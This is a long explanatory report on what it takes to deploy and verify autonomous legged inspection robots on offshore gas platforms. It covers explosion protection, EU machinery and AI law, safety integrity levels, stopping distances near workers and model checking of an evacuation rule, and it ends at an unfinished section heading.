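# Verifiable autonomous robots on offshore platforms and other hazardous sites: what reliable deployment beside human workers requires

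## The work, the hazards and the terms

An inspection robot travels around an industrial site and records readings, images, sounds or gas levels. Companies use these robots on offshore platforms, in refineries and at electricity-grid sites to make rounds that technicians otherwise make on foot, often in places where a leak or an electrical fault could kill someone. Many of the newer ones walk on four legs because industrial plants have many stairs. Inspection is the most-cited commercial reason for building four-legged robots, according to *Stop to Decide* (2026), a paper on how they navigate inspection routes.

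In an empty pump room, the main concern is whether a robot works, but on a stairway that people also use, a machine of 30 or 40 kg can also fall on someone. The duty holder, the company legally responsible for safety on the installation, then needs grounds to believe that the robot will do its job dependably, cannot ignite gas, moves safely near people, and will respond sensibly when the alarm sounds. A regulator has to be able to check those grounds. The manufacturer may not have settled all this before delivery, though buyers sometimes assume it has. In *A review*, a survey of robotics in offshore wind, Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2022) call it a misconception that robots come certified as safe for their first use, and add that no framework ensures their safety over the rest of their working lives.

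### What the robots do

A well-documented early trial took place in 2018 on a North Sea platform that converts power from wind farms into direct current for the cable to shore; it was not a gas platform. *ANYmal in the Field* (Gehring, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2021) describes two weeks of tests there with ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the company ANYbotics. Two of the paper's writers worked for the platform's owner and the rest for ANYbotics. The robot ran more than 30 autonomous missions. A mission is one complete assigned task, in this case a round that starts and ends at the charging station. One round covered 19 points in about 25 minutes. The robot spent only 6 of those minutes inspecting and most of the rest walking.

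At each point the robot aimed a camera at a pressure gauge, a thermometer, an oil level or a valve, and software could turn the image into a value with a confidence level. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of cables and pumps. Microphones picked up the sound of machinery, because failing pumps and leaking gas make distinctive sounds. The inspection list also included the expiry dates on fire extinguishers.

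Across three rooms with 385 instruments, the robot could inspect 92% of the points of interest in the pump room and 85% in the water treatment room. In the ventilation room, where many valves were out of sight, it could inspect only 54%, so a person still has to check the remaining points in all three rooms.

Gauges still need reading on a platform full of electronic sensors, because sensors drift and fail and somebody has to notice. The platform Ivar Aasen has more than 100,000 sensors, according to *Design considerations for mobile offshore Oil & Gas inspection robots*, a student literature review by Hammerlund. Hammerlund divides platform work into scheduled tasks, such as gauge readings, leak checks and alarm tests, and occasional ones, such as operating a valve or dealing with a leak or a fire. Most of the scheduled work needs only looking and listening. Operating a valve changes the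 state of the plant, so a mistake there does immediate damage, unlike a misread gauge.

Robots are now starting on that second kind of work. Spot, another four-legged robot, can carry an arm, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) contains instructions for opening doors and twisting, turning and pulling objects. Laursen reported in the trade press article *Patrolling Robots Take Their Next Steps Offshore* (2025) that the manufacturer Taurob is developing a robot for heavy manual tasks offshore. Marc Dassler, whose company Energy Robotics sells software for such machines, told Laursen that pressing buttons and moving levers is already technically possible, but that workers need to get used to having robots around first. Dassler has a commercial interest, but he is probably right that workers need this time before robots take on such tasks.

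### Who is on the platform

Some platforms have a crew living on board, others get visits, and a few stand empty for most of the year. The industry calls the last two kinds "normally unmanned installations". Pat-El, Mol and Drenth (2016), in *HSE Engineering of Unmanned Wellhead Platforms*, found no uniform definition. The term covers platforms that once had a permanent crew, platforms with occasional crews who may or may not sleep there, and platforms with less than one planned visit in six months. British law does not separate these platforms from permanently crewed ones either. The duty holder describes the platform's status in its safety case, the document in which it argues that the installation is safe. The trade newspaper Upstream reports that the same safety requirements apply whatever the status. The title of the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for offshore oil and gas installations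 that are not permanently attended* is more exact, since people do visit these platforms.

On a crewed platform, a robot shares stairs and walkways with people every day, but someone is at hand when it breaks down. On an empty platform it cannot hurt anyone, but no one is there to recover it if it fails. A visited platform is more difficult because the visitors may never have seen the robot before and take longer to evacuate. Pat-El and colleagues describe crews who cross from a ship by a motion-compensated gangway, after which the ship usually moves away. One vendor estimated that the gangway needs one to two minutes to be ready after an alarm, in addition to the time the ship takes to come back alongside. A robot blocking the route to that gangway is a worse problem than one blocking a corridor on a large crewed platform with several ways out.

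In *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, the British regulator HSE accepts that low occupancy reduces the yearly risk to an individual worker, but refuses to let it reduce the stated failure frequency of a temporary refuge, the place where people shelter during an emergency. Some duty holders had calculated how often per year the refuge would fail to protect people, then multiplied that by the share of the year in which anyone was aboard. With people aboard for 36 days a year, a failure frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, generally accepted as the edge of the intolerable, would appear in the safety case as roughly 1 in 10,000. A similar distinction seems to apply to robots, since how rarely a robot meets people is relevant to a worker's yearly risk but is not evidence of how the robot behaves when it does meet someone.

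### What makes a platform hard for a robot

Parts of a gas platform are hazardous areas, where flammable gas or dust may be present. Equipment there must not be able to ignite it, so a robot needs explosion protection before it may enter.

Hammerlund describes floors of steel plate and grating with steps, sharp edges and corrosion holes, passages as narrow as 0.745 m, and almost no walls for a laser scanner to use as landmarks. Salt water, wind and direct sun also wear down the robot. On the converter platform, Gehring and colleagues found water, oil and fine dust, which can make a painted metal floor very slippery. They also found closed doors, some of which opened only with a badge, and called doors the one major obstacle left to solve. Because of fire safety, not all of the doors could be automated in both directions.

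Radio is another weakness. The converter platform had no wireless network in its working areas, so the team installed one for the tests. An earlier wheeled robot, MIMROex, had trouble with its connection and navigation in rough weather offshore, according to Hammerlund.

Conditions in the 2018 trial were mild by these standards: the platform was usually clean, and most of it was indoors and air-conditioned. The trial is decent evidence that a legged robot can make a round on an offshore structure, but weaker evidence that it could do so on an open gas platform in a winter storm.

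Help is also far away. Ian Peerless of the manufacturer ExRobotics told Laursen that reliability is "the number one hurdle" offshore, because deployment costs so much more there than on land.

### Risks removed and risks added

The first reason to use a robot is that fewer people have to be on site. On a visited platform, it also spares people the journey. Pat-El and colleagues point out that people can fall from a gangway or get caught between it and the installation. A robot kept on the platform can check an alarm without anyone making the crossing. It can also inspect more often. Technicians inspected the converter platform monthly, and Gehring and colleagues thought a robot could do so daily, which would give a small leak less time to grow.

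Robots also bring dangers of their own. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a project that uses drones to inspect mines so that people need not enter. The drones could themselves hit the mine's structure or, at worst, start a fire or an explosion. A robot on a gas platform could likewise be an ignition source.

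The robot can also collide with people or fall on them. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot's legs can move unpredictably when it loses its footing, and that obstacle avoidance covers the body and legs but not the arm. After a sudden stop, people should assume that a Spot with an arm may end up reaching 2 m to either side and 1.2 m to the front or rear. In a passage 0.745 m wide, nobody can stand clear at the side, so the only protection left is distance along the walkway.

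A broken-down robot blocks the same walkway. ANYmal is about 0.6 m wide when standing, which leaves about 15 cm in the narrowest permitted passage. This is a nuisance during a normal shift, but it could trap people during an evacuation.

A missed leak is a less obvious danger, and it can happen even when the robot works properly. If the duty holder cuts back the technicians' rounds because the robot now makes them, the hidden valves in the ventilation room and anything a technician would have smelled will get less attention.

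Finally, people may have to travel to the platform to fetch a robot that breaks down. If a robot saves two visits a year but breaks down and needs fetching three times, it adds a trip. On an empty platform, whether a robot reduces people's overall exposure to hazards therefore depends mostly on its reliability. On a crewed platform, technicians are already there, so the robot prevents less exposure, and how it behaves around people matters much more.

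### The parts of the robot

Evidence that suits one part of a robot may be useless for another, so it helps to consider the parts separately. The main division is between learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, and software that follows written rules.

| Part | Its job on a round | Usually learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Legs, motors, battery, sensors, casing | No |
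| Perception | Finding the robot's place on the map, detecting obstacles and people, reading gauges | Partly: map-matching is ordinary geometry, recognition of objects is mostly learned |
| Movement control | Placing the feet, keeping balance, recovering from a slip | Increasingly, yes |
| Mission decisions | Choosing the next checkpoint, reacting to a blocked path or a lost connection | Usually not: written rules |
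| Remote supervision | Watching from elsewhere and taking control when needed | No: a person with a screen and a radio link |

ANYmal D, a current model, has an all-round laser scanner, wide-angle cameras front and rear, and six depth cameras aimed at the terrain, according to *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025). The 2018 version found its position by matching laser measurements to a map that staff had recorded while steering the robot through the site.

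The technology has changed most in movement control. In 2018 ANYmal used depth images to plan where to put each foot on difficult ground, and engineers could program special manoeuvres for known steps. An engineer could in principle read why it had put a foot where it did. Boston Dynamics now says it uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success, to keep its robots stable on difficult terrain. It also uses visual foundation models, large image-recognition networks trained on broad data, to deal with obstacles. Such training produces a neural network with a great many numerical settings and no explicit rules such as "if the step is wet, shorten the stride".

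Mission decisions have stayed simpler. The 2018 robot searched a graph of permitted positions for the shortest path. Staff had programmed it to wait for instructions at an unknown obstacle and to walk back to its starting point when communication failed. The remote supervisor could take direct control of its movements (teleoperation) at any time. Mission decisions may not stay this simple, as Dassler told Laursen that users can already give robots their inspection tasks through a large language model.

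Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between rules and learning as a compromise, in which rules are often more transparent and easier to verify while learning usually scales better. A working robot combines the two. An engineer can write the rule "stop two metres from a person" and prove properties of it, but whether the robot follows the rule depends on a learned detector detecting the person and a learned walking controller stopping the robot without a fall.

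### One round on a gas platform

In an invented but ordinary case, a four-legged inspection robot with a learned walking controller and no arm makes a round of 20 checkpoints on a crewed gas platform. The round takes about half an hour at the pace of the 2018 trial. A supervisor watches from shore. Midway through, the robot is climbing an outdoor steel stair between two decks when a worker starts up the same stair from below. Then the general alarm sounds, and everyone on board has to go to the muster point.

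The robot could carry on climbing, stand still, back down towards the worker, or sit and switch off its motors. If the radio link also fails, a rule like the one from 2018 would send it back to its starting point, possibly against a stream of people. Detecting the alarm is easier than choosing the right response. In 2018 ANYmal identified the platform's siren by its pattern of frequencies, although the aim then was to check that the siren worked.

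*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking that those requirements are right for the real task and place. Suppose a robot that uses an escape stair is required to stop within one second when the general alarm sounds. If engineers sound the alarm a thousand times and the robot stops in time every time, verification has gone well. But a robot stopped on the stair blocks the escape route, so the requirement is wrong, and no number of further tests against it would reveal that.

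The *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, lighting, people, tasks) in which someone claims the robot is safe. *Limitations & Safety*, from Emesent, a company that supplies equipment for Spot to carry, gives an example: −20 °C to 45 °C, light rain, limited radio interference, and everybody at least 2 m away. It excludes untrained people on site and anyone below the robot or on a ladder near the operating area. The worker on the stair has therefore taken the robot out of a domain like this one just by doing the job. A duty holder can control the weather limit by keeping the robot indoors, but it is much harder to control where sixty people walk.

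A *runtime monitor* is software that checks the robot's behaviour as it works and intervenes when the robot is about to break a stated limit. On the stair, it might track the distance to the worker and halt the climb if that distance falls to two metres. It can act only on the data the sensors supply, and it needs a safe behaviour to switch the robot to.

A *safe state* is a condition in which the robot can remain without endangering people or plant. For much factory machinery, switching off the power comes close. But Spot balances only while its motors are running, and Boston Dynamics warns that it may tip over if they lose power on a slope or a stair. The joints are designed to go loose, because legs locked in a random position would make a fall more likely and its impacts worse. Boston Dynamics' older *Spot User Guide r2.0* instructs users never to stand below the robot on a stairway,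 since a fall from height can cause serious injury or death. According to the same guide, if Spot lost its connection to the controller, it sat down after 3 seconds and cut its motors after 8, and on a stair it might slide or fall while doing so.

If the robot in the example behaves as Spot does, the emergency stop could drop it on the worker. Standing still with the motors running is steadier, but it leaves live electrical equipment blocking the stair while gas may be escaping. The nearest safe state is probably standing on a clear patch of deck at the top of the stair, a few seconds' climb away, but the robot can reach it only if the learned walking controller keeps working.

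## Legal and technical requirements near people and flammable gas

The robot on the stair has to satisfy several sets of rules at once, and no single authority checks all of them.

| Rules | Who has to meet them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety law | Duty holder | HSE in Britain, Havtil in Norway |
| Explosion-protection law | Manufacturer for the robot, duty holder for where it goes | An independent certification body before sale, public authorities afterwards |
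| Machinery law | Manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer itself, but an independent body for some learned safety components |
| Technical standards | Anyone who chooses or agrees to follow them | Certification bodies and buyers |

### Offshore law sets goals

British offshore law took its present shape after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the law set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. A duty holder must now write a safety case and may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts it. The regulator must also accept a revised case if the duty holder later makes a material change. Adding one camera robot to an otherwise unchanged platform probably would not count as a material change, but removing half the crew because robots make their rounds probably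 would count as one.

A prescriptive rule specifies the measure required, such as a handrail of a certain height. American offshore regulation has traditionally relied more on rules of this kind. Inspectors can check compliance by measuring, and companies know when they have complied. But prescriptive rules go out of date, and handrail rules were not written for a 60 kg walking robot. Goal-setting law covers such a robot from its first day on the platform, though it gives the duty holder no numerical target.

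The goal in British law is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 court ruling on a death in a coal mine, a company must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A measure is therefore still compulsory if that burden only slightly outweighs the benefit. HSE expects the duty holder to adopt recognised good practice first, often in the form of published standards, and to use cost calculations only for what remains.

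Suppose the duty holder is considering a second, independent scanner to detect people, which would cost £20,000 over ten years. The scanner would halve the yearly chance that the robot kills someone, which the duty holder puts at 1 in 10,000. Over ten years that prevents 0.0005 deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £1,000, and the duty holder can argue that a cost twenty times as high is grossly disproportionate. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is £10,000, the cost is only twice as high, and the argument largely fails. A robot with a learned walking controller has no long accident record to show which probability is right.

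Norwegian law also sets goals. The regulator, Havtil, says companies must improve continuously, which includes systematically assessing and adopting available technology and new knowledge. A company may therefore have to explain why it still sends technicians on dangerous rounds that robots can make reliably, or why it has not fitted an older robot with a better person detector. Havtil does not specify a level of safety that is good enough, and it warns that past success does not guarantee future success.

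### Keeping the robot from igniting gas

A robot brings many possible ignition sources into a hazardous area, including motor sparks, overheated batteries, static electricity on rubber feet, and strong lasers. How much protection it needs depends on how often gas is present. AgriTechTomorrow's *Explosion-Proof Robotics in ATEX/IECEx Environments* (2025) gives a common rule of thumb that gas is present for more than 1,000 hours a year in Zone 0, 10 to 1,000 hours in Zone 1, and less than 10 hours, or about 0.1% of the year, in Zone 2. The formal definitions use words instead of hours, and the duty holder has to determine the zones for its own site.

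ATEX is the common name for the EU's laws on explosive atmospheres, which cover both equipment and workplaces. IECEx is an international certification scheme, not a law, and uses largely the same technical standards. Many countries outside Europe accept its certificates.

ANYmal X is an explosion-protected relative of the robot from the 2018 trial. Its first customers include the energy company Equinor, according to MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy*, and BP, Shell and others had tested it since 2023. An August 2022 data sheet, ANYbotics' *ANYmal X Technical Specifications*, lists its protection methods as a row of codes:

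| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pxb | Pressurised enclosure: protective gas inside keeps flammable gas out |
| db | Flameproof enclosure: the casing contains an explosion inside it |
| ib | Intrinsic safety: the circuits carry too little energy to ignite gas |
| eb | Increased safety: extra precautions against sparks and hot spots |
| op is | Light from the robot is too weak to ignite gas |
| sb | Special protection: a design outside the usual methods, which needs its own assessment |
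| IIB | Gas group: includes methane, propane and ethylene, but not hydrogen |
| T4 | No exposed surface gets hotter than 135 °C |
| Gb | Protection level suitable for Zones 1 and 2 |

MarineLink reports that the electronics and inspection equipment sit in sealed chambers full of nitrogen, while the battery and the 12 leg actuators (the motor units in the joints) have flameproof enclosures. The pressure inside the nitrogen chambers is higher than outside, so a small leak lets nitrogen out and no flammable gas in. Gas may enter a flameproof enclosure and even explode, but the casing withstands the pressure, and the gaps between its parts are so narrow that hot gas cools on its way out. The legs probably use this method because a rotating joint is hard to keep gas-tight for years. Conductive feet let static charge drain into the deck, and automatic temperature monitoring guards against hot surfaces.

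According to ANYbotics' current product page, *ANYmal X*, the certification body Bureau Veritas has examined the robot's design and issued an ATEX certificate for Zones 1 and 2. The robot may not enter Zone 0 or any area where hydrogen may be present. This could exclude it from a platform's battery room, because some batteries give off hydrogen when they charge. It must charge and refill with nitrogen outside the hazardous area, in a sheltered spot with no flammable material within 2 m. Its stated temperature range is −10 to 50 °C, so it would have to stay indoors on the coldest days in the far north.

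A buyer needs to read the certificate for the exact robot on offer. ANYbotics claimed IECEx compliance in its 2022 data sheet, and Bureau Veritas (2023) announced that it had certified the world's first legged robot for explosive atmospheres. But ANYbotics now says that the IECEx certificate will come only with first production, because it requires an audit of the production line. The 2022 sheet is also out of date on the robot's temperature range and water protection.

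Explosion protection can also conflict with mechanical safety. Pressurised equipment in Zone 1 normally has to cut its own power when the pressure falls too low. This is harmless for a control cabinet, but a legged robot that lost power partway up a staircase would fall. Before letting ANYmal X use stairs, a duty holder should find out what the robot does when a chamber leaks and whether it has time to reach a landing.

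The certificate is good evidence that the robot will not ignite gas while it is within the stated limits and in the condition the certifier examined, but it does not cover whether the robot will notice a person, keep its footing on wet grating or read a gauge correctly. The protection against ignition also depends partly on how the robot behaves. The robot must locate itself correctly to stay out of Zone 0, and a fall down a stair may damage a casing that passed the standard impact test. After a bad fall, a qualified person has to check the enclosures before the robot goes back to work, and if the platform is unstaffed, that person has to travel there.

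### Machinery law and software that learns

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the EU's 2006 machinery directive from 20 January 2027. It also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, while Great Britain has separate regulations derived from the directive. Ignition risks stay under ATEX, because more specific EU law takes precedence over the Machinery Regulation.

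The Regulation does not apply to mobile offshore units or machinery installed on them, or to machinery in a nuclear installation if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. A robot on a fixed gas platform therefore falls under the Regulation, while one on a floating drilling rig probably does not, although both pose the same danger to nearby workers.

Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* reprints Annex III, which contains the technical requirements. Several of them suit legged robots badly. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to its motors, even on a stair. A robot standing on a stair needs the operational stop that Annex III also allows, in which the motors keep their power as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must act as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". The emergency button on the 2022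 ANYmal X disconnected the whole power supply, so it might not meet that condition on a stair.

The rules for autonomous mobile machinery also limit what a duty holder can expect of the remote supervisor. By definition, such a machine performs all its essential safety functions without a person constantly involved. The supervisor watches from time to time, receives alerts and can give limited orders. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, lists stopping the machine, restarting it and sending it to a safe position among these orders. Physical borders or obstacle detection must also keep the machine within a defined working area. A failed radio link must not lead to a hazardous situation, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a supervisor on shore to stop the robot before it hits someone.

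Annex III has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must enable the machine to record data on safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for one year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The movement limit is strict, because a walking robot that slips and slides into the next zone has left its movement space even if its software did not command the move.

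Manufacturers normally assess their own machines before they attach the CE mark. The European Parliament lists six categories that an independent body must assess instead, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. A person detector that is trained and then frozen before it is installed in a robot would need independent assessment if the term covers any behaviour that came from training, but not if it covers only software that changes during use.

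Intertek thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which the European Union gives its reasons, fit a narrower reading somewhat better, since they describe behaviour that evolves during a product's life and machinery that can learn new actions. But the narrower reading would be bad for safety, because a detector that no longer learns can overlook a worker in an unusual posture just as easily as one that does.

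Under the Regulation, a safety function serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk. Detecting a person and stopping clearly qualifies. The learned network that controls walking is harder to classify. A manufacturer could argue that it has no safety function because walking is the robot's ordinary job, even though a fall onto a worker below may be the robot's worst hazard. That argument seems wrong on a stair, where stopping safely depends on the same network.

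After a software update, the robot may walk differently from the way it did when the duty holder tested it. The manufacturer has to cover the updates it foresees at the time of sale in its risk assessment. A change that the manufacturer did not foresee counts as a substantial modification if it adds or increases a risk and calls for certain kinds of new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to assess the machine again. A duty holder who attaches a heavy sensor to the robot could therefore take on the manufacturer's obligations.

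Until this summer, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply to machines alongside these requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves machinery to a part of the Act where most of the requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, robustness and the reporting of serious incidents. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

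The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without those additions for about a year and a half. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The amended AI Act also widens the definition of a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people. The learned walking controller seems to fit this definition. But the Act counts a component as high-risk only if product law also demands an independent assessment, so whether the controller is high-risk again depends on what "self-evolving" means.

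### No finished standard for a robot that balances

Manufacturers usually show that a machine meets the law by following technical standards, but none of the obvious standards fits a legged robot on a gas platform.

| Standard | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Does not address the risks of a robot that travels |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance actively |
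| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not address industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that balance actively | Does not cover explosive atmospheres or nuclear sites |

The international standards organisation revised its robot standard, ISO 10218, last year (ISO, 2025). Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because a robot arm becomes a working machine only when someone installs it with its tools and surroundings. Part 2 covers that installation. A proposal for a new standard on balancing robots, published by the British standards body BSI, describes the gaps in the three existing standards.

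The new draft standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It excludes corrosive environments and extreme climates, both of which an offshore platform may have. ISO's latest page listed it as a committee draft, so the text can change. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

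A manufacturer could combine the finished standard with the explosion-protection standards, but neither would deal with conflicts between them, such as when a pressure loss cuts power to a robot on a stair. This gap also makes it harder to show that risks are ALARP. A duty holder normally starts from recognised good practice, but little exists for this kind of robot in this setting, so the duty holder has to justify more of its choices itself.

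### How rarely a safety function may fail

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when someone needs it. The basic standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that works continuously or often, such as stopping for people, each level sets a band of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
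|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Even the weakest SIL 1 function is allowed to fail dangerously only about once in 11 years of continuous operation. The emergency stop button on the 2022 ANYmal X met level "c" of ISO 13849, a related machinery standard, and that level falls within the SIL 1 band.

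A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to a robot or a single part. To stop for a person, the robot needs a sensor to detect the person, a computer to decide to stop, and a drive system to carry out the stop. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the computer 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the drive system 6 × 10⁻⁷ times. Each rate alone is within the SIL 2 range, but together they add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the whole function only reaches SIL 1.

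These rates describe random hardware faults, such as a broken wire. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 controls its errors mainly through strict rules on how engineers specify, write and test it. A learned detector fits neither approach well. It may miss a worker because of an odd posture or low sun behind the stair even when its hardware is working, and it has no written logic for a reviewer to check line by line.

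The bands are demanding compared with such miss rates. If a robot meets two people an hour and its detector misses one in a thousand, it misses 0.002 people per hour, which is 200 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Not every miss would hurt someone, because the person usually steps aside, but it would be unwise to rely on that in the calculation. The section on repeated trials covers how much testing is needed to support a better figure.

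The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes three ways of using AI in connection with safety functions. AI can be part of the safety function, for example as a learned detector that triggers the stop. It can also control the machine while a conventional safety function protects people, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes too close. Or it can help engineers design the safety function without being part of it. The report describes methods and risks but sets no pass mark.

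BSI says a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow it with the same scope. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC records.

The conventional scanner is the easiest of these options to justify, because engineers already know how to calculate its failure rate. On a flat deck, it could take over most of the learned detector's safety role. It helps less on a stair, where a stop command alone does not make the robot safe.

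### How far away the robot has to stop

For industrial robots that share space with people, engineers calculate a protective separation distance: the smallest distance at which the robot has to start reacting in order to stop before contact. In simplified form it is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D_s + A$$

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s the time it then takes to stop, and D_s the distance it covers while stopping. A allows for how far a hand or arm could reach in before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

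Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that walks at 1.0 m/s, the top speed of ANYmal X. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and another 0.5 s to stop. In those 0.7 s, the person covers 1.12 m. The robot covers 0.20 m while it reacts and, if it slows evenly, 0.25 m while it stops. Adding 0.35 m for the allowances gives a total of about 1.9 m.

More than half of this distance comes from the person, so slowing the robot down helps less than one might expect:

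| Case | Distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 m |
| Robot walks at 0.5 m/s, the maker's recommended speed | 1.7 m |
| Robot takes 0.5 s to react | 2.7 m |
| Robot takes 1.0 s to stop, for example on wet grating | 3.0 m |

A slow camera system therefore adds more to the required separation distance than a fast walking pace does. Corners are also a problem because the robot cannot detect people behind them. Where a wall or tank hides the next 2 m of walkway, the robot would have to move very slowly, and even then a person might walk into it.

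A passage would have to be about 3 m wide for a person to walk past ANYmal X at a distance of 1.9 m, which is four times the width of the narrowest passages offshore. On most walkways the robot will have to stop every time it meets someone, and one of them will have to back up to a wider place. A duty holder who wants robots and people on the same route needs to mark these places in advance.

The formula was written for industrial robot installations, where the typical robot is an arm bolted to the floor. Engineers can measure the arm's stopping distance with the heaviest load at the highest speed, and the arm stays in place after stopping. A walking robot's stopping distance depends on the floor, the slope, the load and how its learned controller moves its feet, so a figure measured in a dry workshop may be too short for a wet deck. The robot may also fall over after stopping. For a Spot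 with an arm, allowing for the maker's warning about its reach after a sudden stop would add up to 1.2 m in front, increasing the distance from 1.9 m to as much as 3.1 m.

The distance calculation does not work on a stair, because a robot that slips above a worker keeps moving after the command to stop, and no distance on the same flight is clearly enough. The duty holder has to control access to the stair, for example by letting the robot start only when the flight is empty and by warning people to wait. A 5 m flight takes ten seconds at 0.5 m/s, so the crew would not wait long, but someone could still step onto the stair in that time.

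## Proofs and probability models of the robot's decisions

A rule such as "start up the stair only when the flight is empty" takes a few lines of ordinary code. The code handles a limited number of situations, because the stair is either empty or occupied, the alarm is on or off, and the battery has enough charge or too little. A computer can check every combination to confirm that the robot never starts when it should wait. This is a simple case of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property.

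No one can formally verify the whole robot, because a foot can land on wet grating in endlessly many ways and no one can list everything a camera might record. Even perception software without learned components is hard to prove correct. In 2022, the program verification contest VerifyThis used space-robot software that thins out the cloud of points from a 3D sensor. Teams had to prove five properties, including that the program always finishes and that its output is a correct thinned version of the input. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best teams scored two out of five and that none proved the output correct.

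Mission decisions are much easier to verify. Engineers can write them as a state machine, a list of modes such as "inspecting", "waiting" and "returning" with exact conditions for switching between them. Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, of NASA's Ames Research Center, build decision software from nested state machines and verify it formally. Such a proof covers only what the robot decides to do next. Proofs about learned neural networks need other methods, which the next section describes.

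### From an alarm rule to a counterexample

Suppose the duty holder requires the robot to reach its refuge, a parking bay clear of all escape routes, within 60 seconds whenever the alarm sounds.

The next step is to write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "always" and F means "at some later point", so the rule becomes

$$G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow F_{\le 60}\ \text{refuge})$$

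Writing it this way raises the questions of whether the 60 seconds start when the siren starts or when the robot recognises it, and whether the robot must still go if the alarm stops after 20 seconds. Someone has to settle these points before a proof is meaningful.

Engineers then build a model of the decision software and its surroundings. In a very small model, the robot can be in five places in a row: upper deck, stair head, stair, stair foot and bay. Each move takes 10 seconds, so the longest trip takes 40 seconds. The stair is either clear or blocked. The alarm is either off or has been on for 0 to 60 seconds, counted in steps of 10, which makes eight possibilities. The model therefore has 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 states.

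Model checking is an automatic search through every state of such a model. If the stair always stays clear, the search finds no way to break the rule. But suppose a person may step onto the stair at any moment and stay there, and the robot follows the rule from the 2018 trial and waits at an unknown obstacle. The model checker then returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement:

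| Time since alarm | Robot | Stair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Upper deck | Clear |
| 10 s | Stair head | Blocked |
| 20 s | Waiting at stair head | Blocked |
| 60 s | Still waiting at stair head | Blocked |

An engineer has to work out whether a counterexample like this comes from a fault in the robot's rules, a mistake in the model or a bad requirement. Assuming that nobody stays on the stair for more than 20 seconds would not rule out further counterexamples, even though 40 + 20 = 60. The model checker would then produce a case in which a second person steps on just as the first steps off, which will happen when sixty people are evacuating.

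A second bay on the upper deck is a better repair, because the robot can turn round and go there if it finds the stair blocked. But if it also turns back whenever the stair clears, there is a new counterexample in which someone steps onto the stair each time the robot arrives and off each time it leaves, and the robot walks back and forth until the time runs out. The robot must therefore keep to the upper bay once it has chosen it. In the worst remaining case, the robot is on the stair after 20 seconds when someone blocks the way down, and it reaches the upper bay after 50 seconds. This still assumes that nobody is standing behind it.

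Physical tests would probably miss the back-and-forth case, because someone would have to step on and off the stair at exactly the moments that trigger it. The best reason to use a model checker is that it finds this case as easily as any other.

The drawback is that models grow quickly, which computer scientists call state explosion. If the 80-state model also has to record which of 20 checkpoints the robot has completed, the number of states rises to 80 × 2²⁰, or about 84 million.

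### What exact wording revealed about an inspection rover

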